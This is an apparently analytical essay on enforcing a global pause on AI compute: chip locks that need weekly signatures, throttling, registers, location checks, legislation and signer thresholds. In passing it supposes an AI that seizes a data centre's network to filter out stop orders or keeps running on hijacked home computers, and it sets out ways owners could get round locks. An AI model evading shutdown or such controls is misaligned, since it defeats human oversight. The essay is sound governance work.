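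Slower growth afterwards would matter much more than the pause itself. Whitfill and colleagues modelled what would happen if growth in OpenAI's compute slowed after about 2028, as the company forecasts. An AI that completes half of the month-long tasks it attempts would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. One that completes 80% of them would arrive seven years later than on the old trend. These figures assume that AI cannot speed up its own research without more compute.

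A gradual return would avoid the sudden jump. If available compute doubled every three months, it would return to full strength in 10 months from a tenth, or 20 months from a hundredth, and developers could test new models at each step. A permission could restore compute gradually if it also set the same speed limit for every chip, but not if it only turned chips on or off.

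## How could chips be built to stop unless they are signed for each week?

Under Buterin's proposal, manufacturers would put a trusted module, a small security chip, on every industrial-scale AI chip. The module would need three signatures each week to let the AI chip keep running, one from each of three major international bodies, at least one of them with no military ties. Since all three signatures are required, any one of the bodies could start a pause by not signing.

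The signatures would be the same for every device. The three bodies might sign a message such as "AI chips may run in week 200", which doesn't identify any chip, owner or country. Modules in Texas and Shenzhen would check these signatures against the same public keys and get the same result.

Authorization is all-or-nothing because the same signatures work on every chip. Suppose a government wants its army's chips to keep working through a pause. If the pause is a law ordering data centres to shut down, the government can write an exemption into it. Under the signing scheme, the army's chips need that week's signatures, and anyone else who gets a copy can use them too, so the government has to either let everybody's chips run or stop its own.

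Buterin adds a zero-knowledge proof only "if desired", but the all-or-nothing property is much weaker without it. The three bodies could sign in private and give the signatures to one army, which would have good reason to keep them secret. To prevent this, each module would also require proof that the signatures had appeared on a blockchain, where anybody could copy them. A module is too small to download and check a whole blockchain, but a zero-knowledge proof can be short enough for it to check. The proof would have to show that the blockchain was the real one and not a private copy.

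Buterin also expects the weekly signature requirement to discourage governments from extending the scheme to home computers, since people would find it annoying to go online for each signature. That seems optimistic, because most laptops and phones are online all the time and could fetch a signature without their owners noticing.

### Why not send a stop message?

A simpler design would let chips run until they received a signed order to stop, but an owner could block the order by unplugging the network cable. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, points out that an "off" signal can't reliably reach a chip that is in an unknown place, shielded from radio and disconnected from the internet. An AI that had taken over a data centre's network could also filter out the order.

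A chip that needs a new signature each week stops if the signature doesn't arrive, so blocking the signature only stops the chip sooner. Engineers call this a dead man's switch, like the handle a train driver has to keep holding. Nobody needs to know where a chip is to stop it, as long as it has the lock.

Accidents can also stop the chips. A broken cable or a fire at a signing office could shut down data centres whose operators had done nothing wrong. Petrie suggests making each licence last for days, so that people have time to restore the connection, and keeping satellite links or couriers in reserve. Buterin's signatures would be easier to deliver than Petrie's licences, because a radio station could broadcast the same ones to everybody. A data centre with no internet connection could receive them without sending anything out.

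### What have engineers designed so far?

Buterin doesn't explain how the module would stop the AI chip, and a separate module gives an attacker one obvious thing to bypass. Petrie's design scatters thousands of small "security blocks" through the AI chip itself. Each block controls something simple but essential, such as addition or data routing, and keeps an allowance of operations. The allowance starts at zero when the chip powers on, rises when the block receives a valid licence, and falls by one with each operation. When it reaches zero, that part of the chip stops working and spoils any computation that depends on it. Attackers usually have to succeed only once, but here they have to defeat thousands of blocks without damaging the circuits next to them.

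A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, mostly for checking signatures. Ten thousand blocks would therefore use about 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors in an Nvidia H100. The estimate for each block is based on published circuits for its parts, and the whole design has not been built. Petrie acknowledges that thousands of extra blocks could complicate a chip's layout, and that a flaw in them could stop legitimate work.

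*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes FlexHEG, a system that surrounds the AI chip and its memory with a tamper-proof enclosure. Inside, a "guarantee processor" handles everything that passes between the chip and the outside world. It could require an unexpired operating licence before the chip ran certain computations, such as those above a size limit, and could block a chip that had not installed a recent update. Petrie and colleagues suggest about three months between updates, but the interval could be shorter. With weekly updates that three bodies had to sign, FlexHEG would come close to Buterin's scheme.

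A pause could be less disruptive if every chip had the same rule against very large computations. A hospital could go on running small ones, and no owner would have a special exemption. But the chips would have to recognize a large training run that somebody had split into small pieces.

Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of FlexHEG is feasible, though they expect early versions to compromise on security and on how sophisticated the rules can be. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) notes that a single guarantee processor is a single point of failure. The published work has not addressed how much passing all of a chip's data through this processor would slow the chip down.

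Both designs are forms of offline licensing, in which a chip checks a signed licence without contacting anyone. *Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) describes the licence as containing a compute budget and an expiry date. RAND, an American research organization, has considered a version that reuses existing parts. According to Ansari, RAND found that H100s already count their operations and data traffic, and that extra logic could keep those counts below a maximum set in the licence. This would be the cheapest approach, but Ansari thinks it would be the weakest against a hostile owner. Manufacturers designed the counters for debugging, and the chip's firmware (its built-in software) can access them. Ansari considers on-chip metering, the category that covers all these designs, technically plausible but says it has no working prototype.

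A lapsed licence could slow a chip to 1% of its normal performance instead of turning it off, so owners could still save their work and run basic checks. If the licences on all chips lapsed, this would produce Buterin's 99% cut.

The most detailed tests so far are of ways to slow chips down. In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, Ma and Forzani (2026) simulated an A100, an older Nvidia data-centre chip, and restricted different parts of its memory system while it ran AI models. They picked out four restrictions that worked well. Cutting a resource to an eighth of its normal level, or making a delay eight times longer, reduced performance by up to 80%. The simulated chip settled at its new speed within about 80,000 clock cycles, less than a ten-thousandth of a second. Each restriction needed at most about 10,000 extra flip-flops (circuits that store one bit), which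 is negligible on such a chip.

But each restriction slows some kinds of work much more than others. Delaying access to the L2 cache, a store of data on the chip, made a model 80% slower at writing its answer but only 3% slower at reading the prompt. Shrinking the cache slowed reading much more than writing. A pause would need several restrictions at once, and most pairs Ma and Forzani tested slowed the chip less than their separate effects would suggest, because those effects overlapped. Even an 80% cut leaves twice as much compute as a 90% cut, the smallest Buterin proposes.

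Petrie's allowance could be more exact. If the weekly permission added only a tenth of the usual number of operations, each chip could do only a tenth of its usual work, of any kind. The three bodies could then raise the number month by month as a pause ended. Ma and Forzani's method would be more useful for slowing a chip within moments of an alarm, though they leave the signed trigger to other designs, including Petrie's.

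### Old permissions and the clock problem

With identical signatures, a chip needs the correct date so that a permission for week 200 expires when that week ends. Buterin doesn't discuss this problem. The chip can't take the date from its owner's network, because the owner may be trying to cheat. A built-in clock with a battery might work, but batteries run out, and an owner who stops the clock can keep using the week 200 permission indefinitely.

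The chip could instead count its operations. Each numbered permission would add one week's worth of operations, and the chip would permanently record the numbers it had used so that none worked twice. Petrie describes a suitable memory made of bits that a chip can write only once. Five years of weekly permissions would need 260 of these bits. Running the chip slowly would make each permission last longer but wouldn't allow more operations.

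The count fails for chips that have been switched off. A chip that was off in week 150 never used permission 150, which is still valid and can be looked up by anyone. If the chip sat in a warehouse for the year before a pause, its owner could feed it the 52 permissions it had missed and run it for the first year of the pause. Most companies wouldn't leave expensive chips idle on purpose, but a government that expected a pause might. Other chips sit idle anyway, waiting for a building or a power supply. If 1% of the world's compute had no lock and another 5% had a year of unused permissions, a pause would cut compute by 94% in its first year instead of 99%.

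Petrie avoids this by having each block generate a large random number, called a nonce, and send it out for signing. The block accepts only a licence that matches its latest nonce. An old licence is useless because the same 128-bit number is very unlikely to come up again. The block needs no clock, and there are no public permissions for an owner to save up.

But each licence now works on only one block of one chip, so the signers could answer an army's requests and ignore everyone else's. Buterin wanted to rule out this kind of exemption, and it is a serious drawback for a pause that is supposed to bind everyone equally. Chandra and colleagues, however, propose licensing individual AI agents, with each licence depending on support from the people the agent affects. The requests also have to leave the data centre. Petrie estimates about 10 kilobytes of outgoing data, and an owner who keeps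 a data centre offline for security reasons may worry about what else could leave with it.

Several compromises are possible, and each leaves a different weakness:

| Compromise | How it would work | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Clock that locks the chip | Every chip accepts the same permission, but a chip whose clock loses power needs an individually signed restart | The signers could restart only the chips they favoured, and an owner might slow the clock |
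| Public list | The signers put all the week's random numbers on one public list and sign the whole list | During a pause, they could openly sign a list containing only one army's chips |
| Blind signatures | The signers sign each random number without being able to see it | They might still learn who sent the request |
| Signed dates | The chip uses a random number only to get the date, then needs the same permission as everyone else | Dishonest time services could help chips that had been idle |

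Signed dates look best for Buterin's purposes. Each week, and whenever it started up, a chip would send a random number to several independent time services. Each service would sign the number and the current date, so that nobody could reuse an old reply. The chip would then accept only that week's universal permission. A time service could keep a particular chip off by not replying. During a pause, no permission would be issued for that week, so honest time services could not keep a chip running.

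To help a favoured owner, every service that the chip checked would have to give it a false date. Even then, if the chip kept a record of the permissions it had used, a false date would unlock only weeks that it had missed, so a chip that had run every week until the pause would get no extra time. The drawbacks are that chips must again send messages out, and that the services add more keys that could be stolen.

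### Tampering and inspection

A determined owner could take a chip into a laboratory and try to disable the lock. The lock doesn't have to stop every attempt, because a few unlocked chips are not enough to train a frontier model. Petrie aims to prevent unauthorized use of 10,000 chips or more. If unlocking one chip took an expert a week, unlocking 10,000 would take about 200 experts a year, and they would have to work in secret.

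A government that designs or makes its own chips is a harder opponent, since it could weaken the lock before the chips left the factory. Petrie focuses mainly on a secret private project with about $1 billion, and treats a state openly trying to unlock chips as the more ambitious case. FlexHEG's designers want their lock to withstand states. Its enclosure would respond to tampering by erasing the chip's secret keys, and could also disable the chip permanently. Ansari would settle for reliable evidence of tampering, comparable to what international inspectors look for at nuclear sites, and thinks perfect protection is the wrong standard. Such evidence would discourage cheating before a pause, but during one it might arrive after the cheaters had trained their model.

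Owners also have reason to fear the lock, because a manufacturer could hide circuits in it that copy their data or let a foreign government switch off only their chips. In November 2026 Buterin called for chips that are open to physical inspection, which would help with both worries. He had already suggested random inspections to verify the pause hardware. Petrie proposes that inspectors take apart a sample of finished chips and compare images of their circuits with the approved design.

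The sample could be fairly small. If a fraction p of all chips contain altered circuits, the chance that n randomly chosen chips include at least one of them is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If 1% of chips were altered, a sample of 300 would include at least one altered chip about 95% of the time. Inspectors would need a sample of about 3,000 for the same odds if only 0.1% were altered. They would still have to spot the alteration among billions of transistors. The sample would also have to be random, which it wouldn't be if a state hid its altered chips from the inspectors.

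Some designs are easier to inspect than others. Petrie's main version stores only public keys, so an owner could let inspectors open a chip without exposing any secret. Petrie and colleagues want the whole FlexHEG design to be open source, so that rival countries could check what they were buying. But each device would still hold a private key, and someone would have to supervise how those keys were put in.

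### How long would it take?

Chips already in use have no such lock and would need other controls. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop this kind of feature, and another four years to get it into enough chips. A project started in January 2027 would therefore finish between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. In the scenario that led Buterin to propose the pause, superintelligence arrives around January 2030.

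AI could shorten the development stage. Roach (2026), in *'This is how AI should be used'*, reports that OpenAI designed its Jalapeño chip with AI assistance and developed it in half the typical time. The same improvement here would save nine months to two years. But rival governments would still have to agree on the design and check it, and AI might not speed that up.

Deployment might also go faster than the estimate. If every manufacturer put the lock in all new industrial chips from the first day, and the world's compute kept growing 2.6-fold a year, locked chips would make up 90% of total compute after 2.4 years and 99% after 4.8 years.

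Petrie earlier proposed a stopgap that would add licensing through firmware, using security hardware that chips already have. It is the fastest option, but a skilled attacker might need to defeat only one component. It could still help with companies that mostly obey the law, especially if a pause became urgent before the new chips were ready.

### Which signatures would last?

The signatures must be impossible to forge for as long as the chips are in use, which could be years. Forgery is especially dangerous because the same permission works on every chip. Anyone who worked out the three private keys could sign a permission each week that unlocked every chip in the world, and post it online.

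Advances in AI made this a much more immediate concern in December 2026. ABC News' *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses in some ways data is protected* (2026) reports that unreleased models from Anthropic and OpenAI had found weaknesses in mathematical problems that protect information online. The companies said the weaknesses did not immediately threaten the public, but they moved up the replacement of their own cryptography by several years, to the first half of 2027. They will not publish their methods, according to Constantin's *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (2026).

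They also did not name the affected systems. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Identified, OpenAI Reproduced Elliptic-Curve Weakness* (2026) reports that the weakness is in elliptic-curve cryptography, a family of methods that includes ECDSA, the signature algorithm in Petrie's main design. Cryptographers mostly guess the same, according to Torpey's *Ethereum Founder Says Part of the Network's Cryptography Is 'No Longer Comfortably Safe'* (2026).

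Buterin, the founder in that headline, described BLS12-381, the curve that secures the signatures of the computers running Ethereum, as "maybe within nation-state reach", though he was relying on rumours rather than a published attack. The Ethereum Foundation also warned about BN254, a curve behind some zero-knowledge proofs. A foundation researcher told people to assume it was "cooked", while Ledger's chief technology officer objected that the foundation had named neither an attack nor its cost. Broken proofs would damage the pause less than broken signatures would. If the proofs were broken, the three bodies could fake a proof of publication and secretly license one army, but nobody could run a chip without the bodies' signatures.

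The usual replacements for elliptic curves are "post-quantum" methods, designed to resist quantum computers. One is ML-DSA, a US government standard for signatures. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that a separate Anthropic discovery has weakened the mathematics behind ML-DSA. Anthropic says this does not lead to a practical attack, but it is now somewhat less confident in the standard over the long run. NIST (2026), the US agency that sets these standards, has assessed the result and remains confident in them.

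Ethereum is moving to hash-based cryptography. A hash function turns any input into a short number, and it is extremely hard to work backwards from that number to the input. Hashing suits Buterin's scheme unusually well, because a weekly permission that is the same for every chip can be very simple. Each body could choose a secret number s₀ and hash it 520 times:

s₁ = H(s₀), s₂ = H(s₁), and so on up to s₅₂₀

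Manufacturers would build s₅₂₀ into every chip. In the first week the body would publish s₅₁₉, and any chip could check that hashing it once gave s₅₂₀. The next week's permission would be s₅₁₈, which nobody could work out from s₅₁₉. The chain would last ten years and need no elliptic curves or other public-key mathematics. The body would have to protect s₀ throughout, as it would any signing key.

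This wouldn't work with Petrie's random numbers, because the signers can't prepare answers to numbers that don't exist yet. They would also have to produce far more licences. With 10,000 blocks on each of a million chips and two licences per block each day, five years would take more than 36 trillion. Petrie suggests including some blocks that use secret keys shared with the signers, in case public-key methods fail. Those blocks can't safely accept a universal permission, because every chip would need the same secret, and someone who extracted it from one chip could forge permissions for all of them.

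Requiring three signatures gives some protection against a mathematical breakthrough that makes forgery possible, but only if the three bodies use different signing methods. A forger would then have to break the method of every body that refused to sign. This works well when all three refuse in support of the pause, but if only one refuses, the forger has to break only one method.

Being able to replace a method that failed would also help. *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports a warning from the US National Security Agency that some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later. Petrie would wire the public keys permanently into the chip so that nobody could change them, but this would also prevent repairs. FlexHEG could install a new method in an update, but whoever controlled the updates might also be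 able to remove the lock.

As a compromise, designers could wire several signing methods into each chip from the start and require all of them. The three bodies could retire a broken method with a signed message that applied to every chip, but they could not add a new one. If the last method failed, the chips would have to be replaced.

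## Can the world's industrial-scale compute be found and registered?

The weekly lock works without anyone knowing where a chip is. But millions of industrial chips already exist without the lock, and the only sure way to stop them is to go to the buildings that house them and switch them off. Planners also need to know roughly how much compute the world has, or they can't tell whether 90% of it has stopped. A register of chips would help with both problems. Buterin mentions proposals to register hardware and verify its location, then describes weekly signatures as a "more advanced approach".

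Each entry would list the chip's identity and speed, whether it has the lock, who owns and operates it, and which building it is in. Owners would report whenever they sold, moved or scrapped a chip. Many recent data-centre chips hold their own private key, so each can prove its identity by signing a message. The register would not need to record how the chips are used. It would have to cover far more than the AI laboratories' chips, because the leading developers probably use less than half of the world's compute.

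The United States briefly had a similar system. Ansari describes a 2023 executive order that required reports on computing clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations a second, with connections faster than 100 gigabits a second. A later order revoked it in January 2025. Ansari thinks the 2023 order showed that governments can run such a system. But it relied on companies' own figures, and nobody tested how accurate those figures would be if a company wanted to hide something.

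### Following chips from the factory

New chips are fairly easy to count because so few companies make them. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made over 90% of the world's advanced semiconductors as of 2023, according to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the American think tank CSIS. TSMC's production records, together with those of the companies that design the chips, would give a good count of most new AI chips.

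The records get worse once the chips leave the factory. Server makers build the chips into computers and sell these to cloud companies and dealers, who may resell them. Mollman's *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (2026) reports that Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told a Senate committee on 3 December 2026 that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China. The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026) adds that he blamed a "very complicated" supply chain.

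Sales records can also list the wrong owner, even when they count the chips correctly. CSIS notes that the Chinese technology company Huawei allegedly obtained more than two million chips from TSMC through front companies.

Estimates of smuggling are rough. The 2025 Tom's Hardware article *White House considering chip tracking to curb AI hardware smuggling to China* cited reports that Chinese companies had obtained over $1 billion of Nvidia chips in three months. *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support* describes a single March 2026 case in which prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to send $2.5 billion of AI chips to China.

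These sums buy little compared with the world's stock of compute. At $35,000 a chip, $1 billion every three months buys about 115,000 chips a year. Even if each chip were worth two and a half H100s, that would be about 0.6% of the 50 million H100s' worth of compute that the world should have by the end of 2026. If the true figure were ten times larger, the world could still cut its compute by 90% without finding these chips, but not by 99%.

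Even a small percentage of chips can be dangerous if they are all in one place. A hundred thousand H100s running at 40% of their top speed would pass SB 1047's training threshold in about a month. A pause could therefore meet its target and still miss a site able to train a powerful model.

Cloud companies' records fill some of the gaps. Ansari rates them as usable now, because providers already log which chips each customer rents and for how long. The records don't cover chips that a company runs privately, and nobody adds them up across providers. Informants may be better than these records at exposing deliberate fraud. In May 2026 the US Senate passed a bill to reward people who report chip smuggling, according to the Office of Senator Warner (2026).

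### Electricity, heat and inspectors

Large data centres are hard to hide. An H100 uses about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so 100,000 of them need about 140 megawatts, more than 100,000 American homes use. The electricity company knows about a customer that size unless the site generates its own power. Even then, the site still gives off heat, and Ansari notes that infrared images can reveal undeclared data centres.

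Small sites stand out much less. Ansari cites BLOOM, an early large language model, which used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day while it trained. That is an average of 150 kilowatts, or about as much as 125 homes use. Power use alone also can't show whether a building is training an AI or modelling the climate, and Ansari found no published estimate of how often this method raises false alarms.

The method should work better during a pause than before one, because inspectors would no longer have to work out what a registered AI data centre was computing. If it was meant to be off but was still giving out a lot of heat, they would have reason to visit.

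Inspectors could visit a site, pick chips at random from the register, and ask to see them. If the owner had secretly moved 5% of the site's chips, a sample of 60 would include at least one missing chip about 95% of the time. The visit has to be a surprise, or the owner could bring the chips back for the day. Each chip should also sign a message, so that the owner can't replace a missing chip with a dead one. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that inspectors who could examine hardware and question staff would make it extremely difficult to hide an unapproved training run. That seems right, but only for sites that inspectors know about and can enter.

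### Timing a chip's replies

Satellite navigation is impractical inside a data centre, as Tom's Hardware points out. Another way to locate a chip is to measure how long it takes to answer a message. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a paper from the AI policy think tank IAPS, compared several methods and found this one the most promising.

Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* gives the example of a chip that should be in Malaysia. A trusted "landmark" server at a known location sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply, and the server measures the delay. If the round trip takes t milliseconds, the chip can be no further away than

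distance = speed × t / 2

Light covers about 300 km in a millisecond in a vacuum and about 200 km in optical fibre. If a server in Kuala Lumpur messages a chip and gets a reply 4 milliseconds later, the chip is within 600 km, or within 400 km if the signal went by fibre. A reply from the Chinese island of Hainan, about 1,900 km away, would take at least 12.7 milliseconds, so the chip isn't in China.

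An owner can delay a chip's reply but can't make it travel faster than light, so delaying only widens the area where the chip might be. The area also widens when the owner is honest, because internet traffic takes indirect routes and waits in queues. If the reply took 15 milliseconds, the fibre limit of 1,500 km would still rule out Hainan, but the vacuum limit of 2,250 km wouldn't. Officials can't safely rely on the fibre limit against a government, which could build a chain of radio links that carries signals nearly as fast as light in a vacuum.

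More servers give faster replies and a better estimate of a chip's location. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites research suggesting that fewer than 500 servers could give good accuracy worldwide. Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* puts the median error at about 60 miles. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that Georgetown University researchers estimate an error of about 20 miles at best.

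Any of these figures is accurate enough to identify the country in most cases, which is what export controls require. Enforcing a pause would also require locating the building, and a circle with a 20-mile radius covers more than 3,000 square kilometres. The owner would therefore have to declare an address, which the timing measurements could disprove but not confirm.

Thieves could defeat the method by extracting a chip's private key and putting it in a small computer next to the landmark server. A chip that is unplugged or on a private network never replies. A register is most useful when a chip doesn't reply, because inspectors would know which chips should have replied and where to start looking.

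Timing also can't show who is using a chip, which is a serious weakness for export controls. In Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026), the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, refers to reports that Chinese developers are using the internet to access American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. This weakness matters much less for a pause, which would stop the chip for every user.

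### What the United States is about to require

The Chip Security Act may become the first law to require something like this. A House committee approved it in March 2026, a week after prosecutors indicted a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro over alleged smuggling, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that congressional leaders have agreed to add the Act to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Scott gave the last approval needed for this on 3 December.

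Under the committee's version, the Commerce Department would have up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips that companies export or move within a foreign country. The department could choose timed replies, but Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that on-site audits alone would also satisfy the bill. Rehman adds that the bill should call for random audits instead of "periodic" ones. If the department chose audits alone, the Act might produce inventories but no location checks.

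The Act would also leave out chips inside the United States. This makes sense for a law against smuggling, but a global register without American data centres would be nearly useless.

The Act also would not provide an off switch. The Center for AI Safety, which supports the bill, has told critics who fear kill switches that the bill "explicitly forbids" them. The wording it quotes is weaker and only rules out reading the Act as requiring one. The government could not use the Act to order Buterin's lock, but a manufacturer could still add it voluntarily.

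The chip industry objected mainly on practical grounds, and in March the Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster says Nvidia representatives privately told him the company could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

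Nvidia has since made the objection hard to sustain. On 30 November 2026, it announced that it would require "neoclouds" (newer companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use its tracking software, Fleet Intelligence. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), the software uses data from the servers and the delay in their communications to check whether chips are where they should be. It already covers more than 100,000 chips. Even if each chip were five times as fast as an H100, together they would provide only about 1% of the world's compute.

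Voltgrid News notes that Nvidia has given no start date for the requirement, and that only Nvidia's two newest generations of chips, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, can sign reports about themselves. The second limit is fairly minor, because if the world's compute grows 2.6-fold a year, chips more than two years old make up only about 15% of it. A bigger gap is that Nvidia's software won't track the AI chips designed by Google, Amazon and Huawei.

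China is unlikely to accept an American tracking system. In 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over claims that the company's chips could report their location and be shut down remotely, as Schneier (2025) describes in *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*. A register for a pause would have to list American chips as well as Chinese ones, and the landmark servers could not all belong to one side.

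### How long until the switch is useful?

The lock can only stop chips that have it. Suppose the world's compute doubles every year, nobody retires any chips, and every new chip has the lock from a certain day. Older chips would still make up 10% of the total after 3.3 years and 1% after 6.6 years. Those are the earliest points at which the lock alone could achieve Buterin's 90% and 99% cuts.

Actual growth is faster, and owners do retire chips. If the total grows by a factor of g each year and owners retire a fraction r of the older chips, the older chips' share after t years is

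((1 − r) / g)^t

Nobody has a good worldwide figure for r. Companies commonly write off servers over five or six years, so 15% a year is a reasonable guess. In the table, the growth rate of 2.6 is Epoch AI's estimate for the latest year, and 3.3 is its estimate of the average since 2022. The rate of 1.5 represents a sharp slowdown in investment.

| Growth of total compute per year | Years to a 90% cut, no retirement | Years to a 90% cut, 15% retired yearly | Years to a 99% cut, no retirement | Years to a 99% cut, 15% retired yearly |
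|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5× | 5.7 | 4.1 | 11.4 | 8.1 |
| 2× | 3.3 | 2.7 | 6.6 | 5.4 |
| 2.6× | 2.4 | 2.1 | 4.8 | 4.1 |
| 3.3× | 1.9 | 1.7 | 3.9 | 3.4 |

The time to a 90% or 99% cut is counted from when manufacturers ship the first locked chips. Ansari cites a range of 18 months to four years for development. If development began in January 2027, 2.6-fold growth with chip retirement would make a 90% cut possible between mid-2030 and early 2033, and a 99% cut possible between mid-2032 and early 2035. All of these dates fall after January 2030, when Buterin's five years end.

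The percentages also obscure how much compute would keep running. If no chips are retired, a pause that relies on the lock alone would leave on every chip that existed when the lock was introduced. At 2.6-fold annual growth, a lock introduced in mid-2028 would leave about 210 million H100s' worth of compute running through a pause in 2030, more than four times what the world has now. Each year of delay in introducing the lock multiplies that amount by 2.6, so an imperfect lock introduced soon might be more useful than an excellent one introduced in 2031.

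### Dealing with the older chips

Retrofitting older chips through firmware updates is one way to speed this up. AI Frontiers quotes James Petrie, who designed the off-switch described earlier and is a former Intel firmware engineer. He doubts that adding location checks this way would be much work for Nvidia. His firmware licence, the weaker stopgap, could reach older chips by the same route. An update that reached half of the older chips would make a 90% cut possible about seven months sooner. One that reached 90% of them would make it possible immediately, at least against owners who didn't try to remove the update.

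Governments could also order older sites to shut down during a pause. If half of the world's compute had the lock, they would have to shut down 80% of the rest to cut total compute by 90%, and 98% of the rest to cut it by 99%. The 90% cut looks achievable because the biggest sites are easy to find, but the 99% cut would require finding nearly all the compute without the lock. A government could exempt its own army's older chips from such a law.

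It might be easier to get rid of the older chips before a pause begins. If compute grows 2.6-fold a year, chips from before the lock would make up less than 6% of the world's compute three years after its introduction. A law could then require owners to scrap them, or governments could buy them. The world would lose a few months of compute growth but reach nearly full coverage almost two years earlier than by waiting. Collecting the chips during a pause would be much harder, because any that still ran without permission would be extremely valuable.

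None of this helps with new chips that never get the lock. If they make up a fraction u of new compute, the lock can never cut more than 1 − u of the total. With u at 5% and the same growth and retirement assumptions, a 90% cut would take 2.6 years instead of 2.1, and a 99% cut would be impossible. With u at 10%, the possible cut would approach 90% but never reach it.

The most likely source of such chips is China. If each of the two million chips that Huawei allegedly obtained from TSMC has about 40% of an H100's speed, together they equal about 800,000 H100s, or 1.6% of the stock expected at the end of 2026. Those chips alone would rule out a 99% cut today. China's future share depends on how fast its factories expand. The American defence bill would restrict sales and servicing of the machines that make advanced chips, according to Faisal, which would slow Chinese production. But it would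 also bar Nvidia from selling Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, which gives Chinese companies more reason to make their own. That may serve export controls well, but it is better for a pause if China uses locked American chips than unlocked Chinese ones.

### Where does industrial hardware end?

Buterin exempts consumer devices and aims to cut compute by no more than 99%, partly to avoid putting kill switches in laptops or forcing harsh measures on small countries. His proposal still needs a definition of industrial-scale compute.

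The simplest test is the product line, since a manufacturer knows whether it is making a chip for data centres. But someone could fill a warehouse with gaming cards to get around it. US export controls use speed, but a speed test would age as badly as SB 1047's cost threshold. A top consumer graphics card has about a fifth of an H100's speed. If consumer cards got 40% faster each year, they would match today's H100 in under five years, and a rule based on speed would then cover gaming computers.

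A better test is the speed of the links between chips. Training a large model requires thousands of chips to exchange data almost constantly, so data-centre chips have extremely fast links that no home user needs. Manufacturers could put the lock in every chip with such links, and the rule would not have to change each time chips got faster.

The register also needs a minimum size for the sites it covers. The 2023 executive order's threshold of 10²⁰ operations a second, equal to about 100,000 H100s, is much too high for this purpose. Five unregistered sites just below it would hold about 1% of the world's compute, and fifty would hold 10%. With a threshold of 1,000 H100s, about 500 unregistered sites would be needed to hold 1%, and most university departments and small companies would still be exempt.

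Hidden sites might try to train a model together, and Ansari lists this kind of distributed training among the main threats to controls on compute. How well it works depends on the network. A model with 100 billion parameters produces about 200 gigabytes of updates for its machines to share. Sending them takes 16 seconds at 100 gigabits a second, less than three minutes at 10 gigabits a second, and about nine hours over a home connection that uploads 50 megabits a second. Compressing the updates and sharing them less often could make a network of small professional sites practical, but home computers would still be much slower.

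Home computers are a more serious gap for running models than for training them. If 100 million gaming computers averaged a twentieth of an H100's speed, they would equal 5 million H100s, ten times the industrial compute that a 99% cut would leave today. Each could run a small model without fast links to the others. An AI that had already broken into them could keep running through a pause, and the best protection against that would be the secure operating systems on d/acc's original list.

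## Who would hold the signing keys, and could they be trusted?

Buterin doesn't name the three international bodies that would sign each week's permission. Under his 3-of-3 rule, any one of them could stop the world's industrial AI chips by not signing. Freese (2026), in *The Pause Button Nobody Owns*, argues that a pause button is mainly a matter of political authority and should belong to somebody outside the AI race who has the legitimate power to stop it. No organization has that authority today.

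### Why three out of three?

The obvious alternative is a 2-of-3 rule, under which chips run if any two bodies sign. It protects much better against accidents. Suppose each body has a 0.1% chance each week of wrongly failing to sign, perhaps because of a computer fault or a strike, and that the failures are independent. Under 3-of-3, a single failure stops the chips, so the chance of at least one false halt in a year is

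1 − 0.999^(3 × 52) ≈ 14%

Under a 2-of-3 rule, two bodies would have to fail in the same week. The chance of that is about three in a million each week, or 0.016% a year.

In a real emergency, a pause is more likely to hold under 3-of-3 than under 2-of-3. Suppose each body independently has a 30% chance of having been captured by people who want the chips to keep running. Under 3-of-3, the pause fails only if they have captured all three bodies, a 2.7% chance (0.3³). Under 2-of-3, they need only two, and the chance rises to 21.6%.

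Buterin's choice therefore makes sense if a failed pause would be much worse than a false one. If each false pause lasted a week, the world would lose an average of about one day of AI computing a year. Most of that loss could be avoided with a small change, letting chips accept either this week's permission or last week's. Computing would then halt only after two weeks in a row without a new permission, and the yearly chance of a false pause would fall to about 0.05%. However, a genuine pause would start up to a week later.

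More signers would also help. If four of five bodies must sign, accidental halts are about as rare as with overlapping permissions, and the pause fails only slightly more often than under a 3-of-3 rule.

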